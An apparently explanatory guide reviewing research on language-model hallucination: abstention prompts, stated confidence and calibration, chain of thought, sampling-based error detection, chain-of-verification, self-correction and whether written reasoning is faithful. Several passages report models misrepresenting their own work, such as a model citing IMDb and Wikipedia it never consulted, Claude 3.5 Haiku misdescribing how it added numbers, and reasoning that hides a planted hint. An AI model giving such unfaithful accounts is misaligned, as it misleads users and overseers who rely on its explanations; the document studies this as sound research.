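Guo and colleagues warn that merely adding "I don't know" as an option can increase wrong answers, but in some tests it reduced them. For GPT-5.2, wrong answers rose by 3% on the real cases and fell by 2% on the American licensing exam. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrong answers fell by 6% on the real cases and rose by 7% on the exam. Only four of the 17 models changed as expected, choosing "I don't know" in place of some of their other answers.

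These results may not apply to ordinary chats, where a model writes its own reply and can explain what it is unsure about. But they show that offering the option is not enough in some formats, even with an instruction on when to use it.

### The cost of withheld answers

Whether an abstention prompt helps depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The table converts GPT-5 mini's PopQA results from Zong and colleagues to counts per 100 questions and scores them under three different penalties for a wrong answer. Abstentions score zero.

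| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45 | 52 | 3 | 45 | −6 | −110 |
| Permission | 23 | 6 | 71 | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 | 36 | 16 | −24 |
| Confidence threshold | 38 | 18 | 44 | 38 | 20 | −16 |

I-CALM gave about 14 more right answers than permission, but also about 14 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better prompt only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, only permission scored above zero, even though it led the model to withhold more than half of the right answers. The confidence threshold might also score above zero with a stricter cut-off, since the one in the table only matches I-CALM's coverage.

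When Zong and colleagues added the principles to the payoffs and stated confidence, GPT-5 mini withheld a further 13% of its right answers about rare subjects, compared with 9% for common ones, a difference that an average can hide. It also withheld more of its errors about rare subjects. People often ask chatbots for facts that are hard to find elsewhere, and for those facts a withheld answer is a greater loss.

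A prompt can recover some of the withheld answers by asking for a labelled guess after "I don't know". With permission alone, about 36% of GPT-5 mini's best guesses were right, or 26 right answers per 100 questions. With I-CALM, which withheld fewer right answers, about 20% of the guesses were right. A labelled guess is useful to someone who can check it quickly, such as a lawyer who can search for a possible case by name. Someone who cannot check it is safer with a plain "I don't know", because most of the guesses were wrong.

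## How reliable is the confidence a model states?

A prompt that permits abstention separates the questions a model answers from those it declines. Asking the model how confident it is could give readers more detail, since they might accept an answer marked 99% and look up one marked 60%. This works only if the stated confidence is related to the chance that the answer is right.

### Ways to ask for confidence

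| What the model gives | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| A percentage | "Answer the question, then give the probability from 0 to 100 that your answer is correct." |
| A rating for each claim | "After each factual claim, give in brackets the probability that it is true." |
| Several candidates | "Give your four best guesses, each with the probability that it is correct." |
| Hedged wording | "If you are unsure of the answer, word it so that a reader can see how unsure you are." |

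The percentage prompt is a shortened version of one from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The original also included an explanation of the scale, on which 50 means a coin flip and 25 means a random guess among four options.

The rating for each claim adapts a prompt from Xiong, Hu and colleagues' *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). They asked the model how confident it was in each step of its reasoning and multiplied these confidences, so five steps at 90% give an overall confidence of 59%.

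Asking for several candidate answers makes the model consider alternatives before it states its confidence as a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, took the idea from psychology, where considering other answers makes people less overconfident. They also had models express confidence by choosing from phrases ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and found that numbers worked at least as well as phrases.

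A request for confidence can also change how often the model answers at all, as it did in the I-CALM experiments.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with its accuracy. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

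ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and Σ means adding up over all the groups. Zero is perfect. For ten invented answers, the calculation is:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

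The ECE is 0.06 + 0.08 + 0 = 0.14. This result means little with so few answers, and even in large tests the ECE depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between groups.

Discrimination is the extent to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The AUC measures it, as in the experiments on readers' judgements. The table has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs, the two are tied in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 5. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is 15/24, or 0.63.

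Now suppose the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 60%. Six are right, so the model is perfectly calibrated and the ECE is zero. But every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUC is 0.5 and the stated confidence is useless for finding the four errors.

Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-4 school maths problems and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It answered 93.6% correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. The expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.064, but the stated confidence could not be used to tell wrong answers from right ones.

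Inaccurate confidence scores are easier to repair when they differ between right and wrong answers than when they are all the same. If a model gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, a developer could find the pattern on questions with known answers and rescale the numbers. If the model gave every answer the same number, rescaling could not separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

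Some researchers prefer the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. The score combines calibration and discrimination, so it may not show how well a model does on each. The ten answers in the table score 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.24 for the model that always gives 60%.

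### Early findings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to make a model's token probabilities less well calibrated, as it did for GPT-4. Tian and colleagues tested whether a stated number would do better. Since companies often did not release token probabilities, they asked each question ten times and used the frequency of the most common answer as an estimate. GPT-4's calibration errors were:

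| Questions | Estimated probability | One guess with stated confidence | Four guesses with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in every case, but the improvement did not always help to find errors. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the answers are when a reader keeps only the most confident ones, averaged over different shares of answers kept. On the science questions, this accuracy was about 0.82 for both the estimated probability and the four-guess prompt, so the four-guess prompt made the numbers more realistic without ranking the answers any better. The results also varied by model, and Claude 1 often did worse with stated confidence than with estimated probabilities.

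Xiong and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using eight sets of questions, many of which required reasoning. Stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and the researchers suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.18 and an average AUC of 0.63. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.38 and 0.55, so its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Other prompts reduced the calibration error, but none was consistently the best, and stated confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were right.

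The two studies are compatible. Stated confidence can be better than a distorted token probability and still be a weak guide to errors.

### Current models

The best models have improved considerably. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A selection of the results, with one human volunteer for comparison, is:

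| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 77% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the 0.188 that someone would get by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same generation. Recent models did not always do well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last, and its confidence had almost no relation to its accuracy.

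The choice of questions probably makes the better models look better than they are. The arithmetic was easy for most of them, and it is easy to recognise that the unknowable questions can only be guessed at. A model could get good discrimination just by telling these two kinds of question apart, which is simpler than noticing an error among similar questions.

How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy averaged 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easy science questions. This pattern occurs when confidence changes too little with difficulty, and people show it too.

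To vary only the difficulty of the question, the researchers asked models to estimate a person's age at death, given only their sex and an age they had reached, and to give the probability that the estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from official life tables. For estimates that had to be within one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34%, but the true probability was about 10%.

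Reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on these life-expectancy questions, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. The two groups also differed in size and age, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A model can estimate life expectancy from general mortality statistics, but to judge whether it has recalled a birthday correctly, it needs some information about the limits of its own knowledge.

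Good calibration on one task does not guarantee it on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models read values from images of charts and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models in the multiple-choice test, averaged 98 but was right 84% of the time. Claude Fable 5 averaged 89 and was right 97% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol looked almost perfectly calibrated, with an average of 98 and an accuracy of 97%, but when nearly every answer gets a number close to 100, the numbers do little to identify the few wrong answers. The quiz had only 34 underlying questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

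Part of the problem may be how models turn internal signals into words. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but the pattern of activity that carries it is almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Further training can also help. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model trained this way expressed low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better calibration and discrimination on 16 tests. Both remedies change the model or its internal activity, which a prompt cannot do directly.

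### Does hedged wording match the model's own variability?

If a model gives different answers when asked the same question again, its wording should reflect that. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, devised a way to measure the match:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It answers the same question 20 more times, and its internal confidence is the share of those answers that do not contradict the first.
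3. Another model rates the decisiveness of the first answer, meaning the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone.
4. The match is 1 minus the difference between decisiveness and internal confidence.

Suppose a model answers "1961" and 8 of the 20 repeats contradict it, so its internal confidence is 0.6. "1961" stated without hedging has a decisiveness of 1 and a match of 0.6. If "It was probably 1961" has a decisiveness of 0.7, the match rises to 0.9. The researchers average the match scores so that each level of internal confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5.

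With an ordinary prompt, five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they stated nearly everything as fact. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra to 0.70 on PopQA, but GPT-4 reached only 0.58, or 0.63 when the prompt included examples. The models hedged more, but often on answers they gave consistently, and they still stated some inconsistent answers without hedging. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* and propose further training to fix it.

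Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, looked for a better prompt. Across 16 models and ten sets of questions, simple requests to express uncertainty produced average scores of only 0.50 to 0.62, even with the best wording chosen for each set. The researchers then had another model write system prompts that describe the chatbot as highly aware of its own certainty and give examples of hedging phrases. The results on PopQA were:

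| Model | Simple request | Hedging examples only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The examples alone account for at least half the gain in each model, so a user can get much of the benefit by listing a range of phrases in the prompt. The full prompt left accuracy largely unchanged, and human judges preferred its answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. These models are old, and the experiment does not show how much the method would help a current reasoning model.

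A good match also does not make an answer true, because by this measure a model should sound certain about a confabulation that it repeats every time.

### What a reader can infer from "90% sure"

If tests show that a model is calibrated on similar questions, about nine in ten of the answers it marks 90% will be right. Without such tests, the stated confidence is most useful for comparing answers. An answer marked 60% probably deserves checking before one marked 95%, provided the model uses the whole scale.

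If a model states 90% confidence in almost every answer, a reader who knows its overall accuracy learns little more from the number. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and states 90% for 66 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Only 73% of the answers marked 90% are right, barely more than the 70% a reader would expect without the stated confidence.

The inference is more likely to fail for rare facts, because questions about them are hard and confidence tends to fall more slowly than accuracy as questions get harder. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident when asked for single words from books, but Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on the same questions.

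The confidence a model states after a leading question may partly reflect the user's own view. Xiong and colleagues tested whether models kept their answers when given hints such as "I think the answer might be ...". With GPT-3.5, the consistency of the answers across hints separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did (an AUC of 0.70 against 0.56). Doubtful answers therefore tended to shift towards or away from a suggestion. The experiment did not measure how hints change the stated confidence. Asking again in a new conversation, without the suggestion, removes the risk.

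In a long answer, "90% sure" may refer to the main conclusion, a typical claim or the whole text. The difference matters because, as with the lawyer's 20 citations, a long list of claims that are each 90% likely to be right will probably include an error. Rating each claim separately removes the ambiguity and shows the reader where to start checking, but the ratings may be inaccurate even if the model is well calibrated on short questions. Tian and colleagues suggested breaking a long answer into a series of short questions, but left testing this to later research.

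## Does telling a model to reason or check its work reduce errors?

Some prompts ask the model to write out its reasoning first, answer several times, or check a draft. Unlike asking for a stated confidence, these methods are meant to improve the answer directly, but they take extra time and text. They help most when the model has to work something out, and much less when it has to recall a fact.

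### Chain-of-thought prompting

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The simplest way to get one is to add "Think step by step" to the question. Another is to put a few solved examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, so the model follows the same pattern.

Suppose a shop has 17 boxes of 24 pencils and sells 39 pencils, and a model is asked how many are left. If it replies with only a number, it has to produce the first digit without writing any calculation. If it first writes "17 × 24 = 408", it only has to subtract 39 from 408, because each new token depends on everything written so far. For the same reason, spelling out "DEEPSEEK" first should make it easier for the model to count the Ds.

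Writing out reasoning steps, known as chain of thought, cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, such as a private person's birthday. The evidence is consistent with this. According to *Exstill* (2026), Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that chain of thought improved answers to arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning problems. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models and found large benefits mainly in maths and logic. On MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects, chain of thought made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

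Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested the instruction on factual tasks with Llama 2 70B Chat. About 41% of the facts in the model's biographies were correct with or without the instruction. When asked to list people in a given profession born in a given city, the model gave more right names per answer with the instruction (0.75, up from 0.55), but also more wrong ones (8.9, up from 3.9).

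Results for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, were better. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that step-by-step prompting raised its accuracy from 30% to 35% on PopQA and from 79% to 82% on TriviaQA, counting answers that matched the reference text. When they graded answers by meaning instead, accuracy rose from 49% to 65% on PopQA and did not improve on TriviaQA, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the grading method.

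### Does the instruction still help newer models?

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested models on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times with each prompt. The table compares "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking.

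| Model | Type | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ordinary | +13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | +11.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | +4.4% (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | +3.1% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | +2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reasoning | −3.3% |

The instruction made replies take 35% to 600% longer for ordinary models and 20% to 80% longer for reasoning models. The gains for ordinary models are also partly due to the comparison with replies where reasoning was forbidden, which made the answers worse. With neither instruction, many models wrote some reasoning, so a user who adds "Think step by step" to an ordinary question should expect less improvement than the table shows.

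Answers can also become less consistent even when average accuracy rises. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2%. Even occasional errors lower this share sharply. A model that answers an easy question correctly 98% of the time has only about a 60% chance of doing so 25 times in a row.

These models are now old. According to *Exstill*, every frontier model now reasons before answering, and developers can often set its reasoning effort. Raising this setting from 25 to 100 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67% to 76% and made its output about 2.5 times as long.

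A prompt may still help with models that automatically adjust how long they reason. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, reports more consistent results from telling such models to "think hard". This advice is based on the researchers' experience, not a controlled experiment.

### Do reasoning models make fewer factual errors?

Training a model to reason does not reliably make it more factual. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar non-reasoning models on six tests of long factual answers. Both reasoning models hallucinated more than their counterparts on all six. On average, 38% of QwQ-32B's claims were correct, compared with 51% for its counterpart.

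*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) tested twelve models on three sets of questions and also found more hallucination after large-scale training in reasoning. The most common source of error was a mistake in the intermediate steps, and the next was a wrong final answer after correct reasoning. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) explains that long reasoning can amplify an early mistake. For example, if the first step places a scientist in the wrong century, later steps may build a consistent but false account of their life.

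Hallucination in reasoning models may come from their training rather than the reasoning itself. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that hallucination can fall when developers combine training on example answers with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, but tends to rise when they use only one. The survey also reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline to answer.

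*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models handle questions about things that do not exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in other models. But letting models reason more did not raise the rate, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low.

More reasoning often changes whether a model answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared replies to the same questions at different effort settings. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped hallucinating on a SimpleQA question at higher effort, it abstained instead of giving the right answer. With gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new hallucinations at higher effort were on questions it had declined at lower effort. More effort therefore made Grok-3 mini more cautious and gpt-oss-20b less cautious, without helping either recall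 many more facts.

### Self-consistency

Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces a single answer with a vote:

1. The model answers the same question several times, independently, with a chain of thought each time.
2. The user or a program collects the final answers and ignores the reasoning.
3. The most common answer wins.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 77% with one answer to 83% with three, 85% with six and 88% with nine. A debate in which copies of the model criticised one another's answers did worse than voting, reaching 83% with nine responses.

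Voting works when mistakes vary more than right answers do. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and four different wrong answers 15% of the time each. With enough samples, the right answer will usually get the most votes. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to about 35% with three samples.

### Disagreement as a warning

A vote needs short answers that a program can count. For longer text, disagreement between samples can instead show which claims to check. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this procedure:

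1. The model writes a passage.
2. It writes 20 more passages in response to the same prompt, with some randomness.
3. For each sentence in the first passage, a model judges whether each of the other passages supports it.
4. The sentence's score is the share of "no" judgements.

If 16 of the 20 passages do not support a sentence, its score is 0.8, and a reader should check it first.

Researchers tested SelfCheckGPT, which scores sentences by how likely they are to be false, on 238 Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 had written, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured how well the scores ranked false sentences first using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that contain errors. SelfCheckGPT reached 93%, compared with 88% for the best measure based on GPT-3's own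 token probabilities and 73% for a random order.

The passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one against 20 samples requires about 160 judgements. Fewer samples may be enough, since the correlation between the method's scores and human ratings of whole passages was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20. Comparing the sentences with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of with other samples raised the correlation to 0.86.

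Semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers to one question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes the procedure:

1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A model groups answers that have the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. Two answers belong in one group if each implies the other.
3. A program calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

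In the simplest version, which needs only the text of the answers, the formula is:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of six, three and one, it is about 0.9, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.3.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. A method that shows the model several of its own answers and asks whether the main one is true scored 0.70.

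The program can group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave a television service's launch date as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", the program treated them as different and raised a false alarm.

The researchers checked biographies written by GPT-4 by splitting them into 150 claims, turning the claims into questions and comparing several answers to each question. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

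The two-answer check of Kalai and colleagues uses the same idea with only two samples, and abstains when they disagree.

### Errors that every sample repeats

All these methods measure how much a model's answers vary, not whether they are true. Each new sample comes from the same parameters and prompt, so it can repeat the same error. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all contain it about 60% of the time. In those cases, self-consistency will select the error, semantic entropy will be zero, and SelfCheckGPT will rate the error as supported by every sample.

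Popular misconceptions can cause this problem, and the researchers behind semantic entropy accordingly claim only to detect arbitrary errors, not consistent ones.

Even when the right answer appears, it may be rare. Cheng and colleagues describe a model that named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first. In one set of 20 samples, only one gave the right answer, *The Kentuckian*. At that rate, a user who asked five times would have about a 23% chance of seeing the right title at least once, and a vote would be unlikely to select it. Rewording the question produces more varied answers, but some errors in the rewording test persisted through 30 paraphrases.

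### How a chain of thought can hide an error

Chain-of-thought prompting can improve accuracy while making the remaining errors harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues found that it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 91% to 98%, but the model's token probabilities became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.77).

Part of the drop may occur because step-by-step reasoning corrects the mistakes the model was unsure about, leaving mostly confident ones. But reasoning can also make the same mistake look more certain. On the Matthau question, a step-by-step prompt led a model to add that its answer was "based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". The answer was still wrong, but the stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

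The researchers then tested eight ways of detecting hallucinations, using three styles of step-by-step prompt, four models, four sets of tasks and two ways of grading the answers. Detection became worse in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. This is a modest tendency, because about half would get worse by chance if the prompts had no effect.

The effect of chain-of-thought prompting varied by method. SelfCheckGPT's yes-or-no version did worse in 68 of 96 combinations. A version that uses a separate program to check for contradictions did worse in 56, and another method that compares samples did worse in 48, or half. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting generally does less harm to methods that compare samples than to those that ask a model to judge its own answer. They tested only open models, most of them small, so the size of the effect in current commercial models is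 unknown.

### Chain-of-verification

In chain-of-verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. As an invented example, suppose a user asks for a short biography of the mathematician Ada Lovelace:

1. **Draft.** The model writes that Lovelace was born in London in 1815, published notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843, and died in 1857. The last date is false.
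2. **Questions.** The user asks for a question to check each claim. The model writes "When and where was Ada Lovelace born?", "When did she publish her notes on the Analytical Engine?" and "When did Ada Lovelace die?"
3. **Separate answers.** The user puts each question in a new conversation that does not contain the draft, replacing "she" with the name. The model answers London in 1815, 1843 and 1852.
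4. **Revision.** The user supplies the draft and the three answers, and asks the model to correct any claim that conflicts with them. The model changes 1857 to 1852.

The disagreement alone does not show which date is right, so a careful user would look it up. But the method leaves only one claim to check instead of three.

If the draft were still in the prompt at step 3, the model would be more likely to repeat the false claim that Lovelace "died in 1857", because models tend to repeat what is already in the text. The question "Did Ada Lovelace die in 1857?" has the same problem even in a new conversation, because it contains the error. Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with such questions whether the fact was right or wrong.

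They tested several versions of the method on Llama 65B. For biographies, the results were:

| Method | Share of facts correct | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions and answers written together, with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Separate answers, then an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

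Hiding the draft helped, but the explicit comparison helped more. Multiplying the columns gives rough counts per biography. With the full method, false facts fell from about 7 to 3.5, while correct facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

Checking removed more of the correct answers when the task was to list people born in a given city. The version that answered all the questions together, without the draft, cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but it also cut correct names by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

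The method is laborious to do by hand. Checking ten claims with the explicit comparison takes 23 prompts: one for the draft, one for the questions, ten to answer them, ten to compare the answers with the draft, and one for the revision.

Chain-of-verification also relies on what the model has learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that it may confirm wrong answers in specialised fields such as engineering. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a search-based system did better than chain-of-verification on very rare facts. Their experiments used a model from early 2023. A current model that already checks its work while reasoning may gain less.

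### Can a model correct itself?

Plain self-critique is easier. The model answers, reviews its answer for problems, then answers again using the review. Unlike in chain-of-verification, the first answer stays in the model's context throughout.

Huang and colleagues argue that telling a model to check its work does not help on reasoning problems unless the model gets outside feedback, such as a calculator's result or confirmation that the answer is wrong. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

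| Model | Questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The likely reason for GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA is that several wrong options in these questions look relevant, and a request to find problems can push the model from the right option to one of them. The wording of the request also affects accuracy. After one review, Llama 2 scored 58% on GSM8K when told to verify its answer and explain, but 43.5% when told to report any serious problems. None of the three wordings tested on Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo improved on the first answer.

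Huang and colleagues point out that some earlier studies reporting large gains from self-correction used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But each question has five options, and replacing rejected answers with random guesses among the remaining options would raise accuracy to about 88% after two rounds, so better reasoning isn't needed to explain most of the gain.

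Other gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. In one study of a writing task with set requirements, the review prompt stated the requirements more fully than the original instructions did. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 82% without review and 75% after self-correction. Users who know what a review should check for can therefore put those criteria in the original request.

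*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite view in its title. Chain-of-verification improved answers without outside feedback, but it did so on factual tasks and mainly by asking new, narrower questions, so it does not contradict Huang and colleagues' results. Reasoning models are a stronger challenge to those results. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI trained its o1 models to recognise their own mistakes while reasoning. The 2023 experiments did not test models with this training, so their results may not apply to current models.

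Correcting a factual error is harder than removing it. In *HalluClean* (2026), Zhao and Zhang had models plan how to check an answer, carry out the plan, decide whether the answer contained a hallucination, and revise the answer if it did. The table shows the results for false answers to factual questions. GPT-4o mini judged whether each hallucination was gone, and a program compared the revision with a reference answer.

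| Model and method | Hallucination removed | Revision close to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, asked directly | 20.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5, HalluClean | 72.5% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, asked directly | 49.0% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HalluClean | 74.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, asked directly | 62.0% | 45.5% |

With HalluClean, GPT-3.5 removed nearly three-quarters of the hallucinations but produced an acceptable answer only about a quarter of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, produced the most acceptable answers without the extra steps.

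Outside information helped the models find errors. In a test where half the answers contained hallucinations, GPT-3.5 with HalluClean classified 66.5% of all the answers correctly. Adding background text to the prompt raised that to 82.3%.

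## Does the reasoning a model writes explain its answer?

Many chatbots show the reasoning behind an answer, and nearly all will justify one on request. A reader can use this text to check whether the answer is right, or to learn why the model gave it. Learning why requires a faithful explanation, one that reflects the process that produced the answer. A plausible explanation only has to make sense to the reader, who can judge that from the text alone. Researchers need experiments to test whether an explanation is faithful.

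*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a faithful explanation. The steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and the explanation must include everything relevant that influenced the answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model works out that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. If the prompt also contained the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model might copy 32 into its last step and not mention the hint. A reader would take this for an addition error and would not learn that the hint caused it.

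### Reasoning first or justification afterwards

A model's answer can depend on reasoning it writes beforehand. If a user asks "Why?" after the model has answered, the answer is already in the prompt when the model writes its justification. The justification cannot have influenced the answer, so at best it accurately describes how the model produced it.

Barez and colleagues report that researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that the model described its method wrongly. The model combined features that calculate with others that work like a lookup table, including one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method gives the same correct sum, but the model had not used it alone, if at all. The model probably gave the schoolbook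 method because its training text contains many explanations of that method and none of the model's own calculations.

Explanations of recalled facts have the same problem. In the earlier example, a model credited its wrong answer about Walter Matthau to websites it had not looked up.

### Planting a hint

The most common test of faithfulness is to add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, and see whether the model mentions it:

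1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint, such as "I think the answer is C".
3. If the answer changes to C, researchers infer that the hint caused the change.
4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

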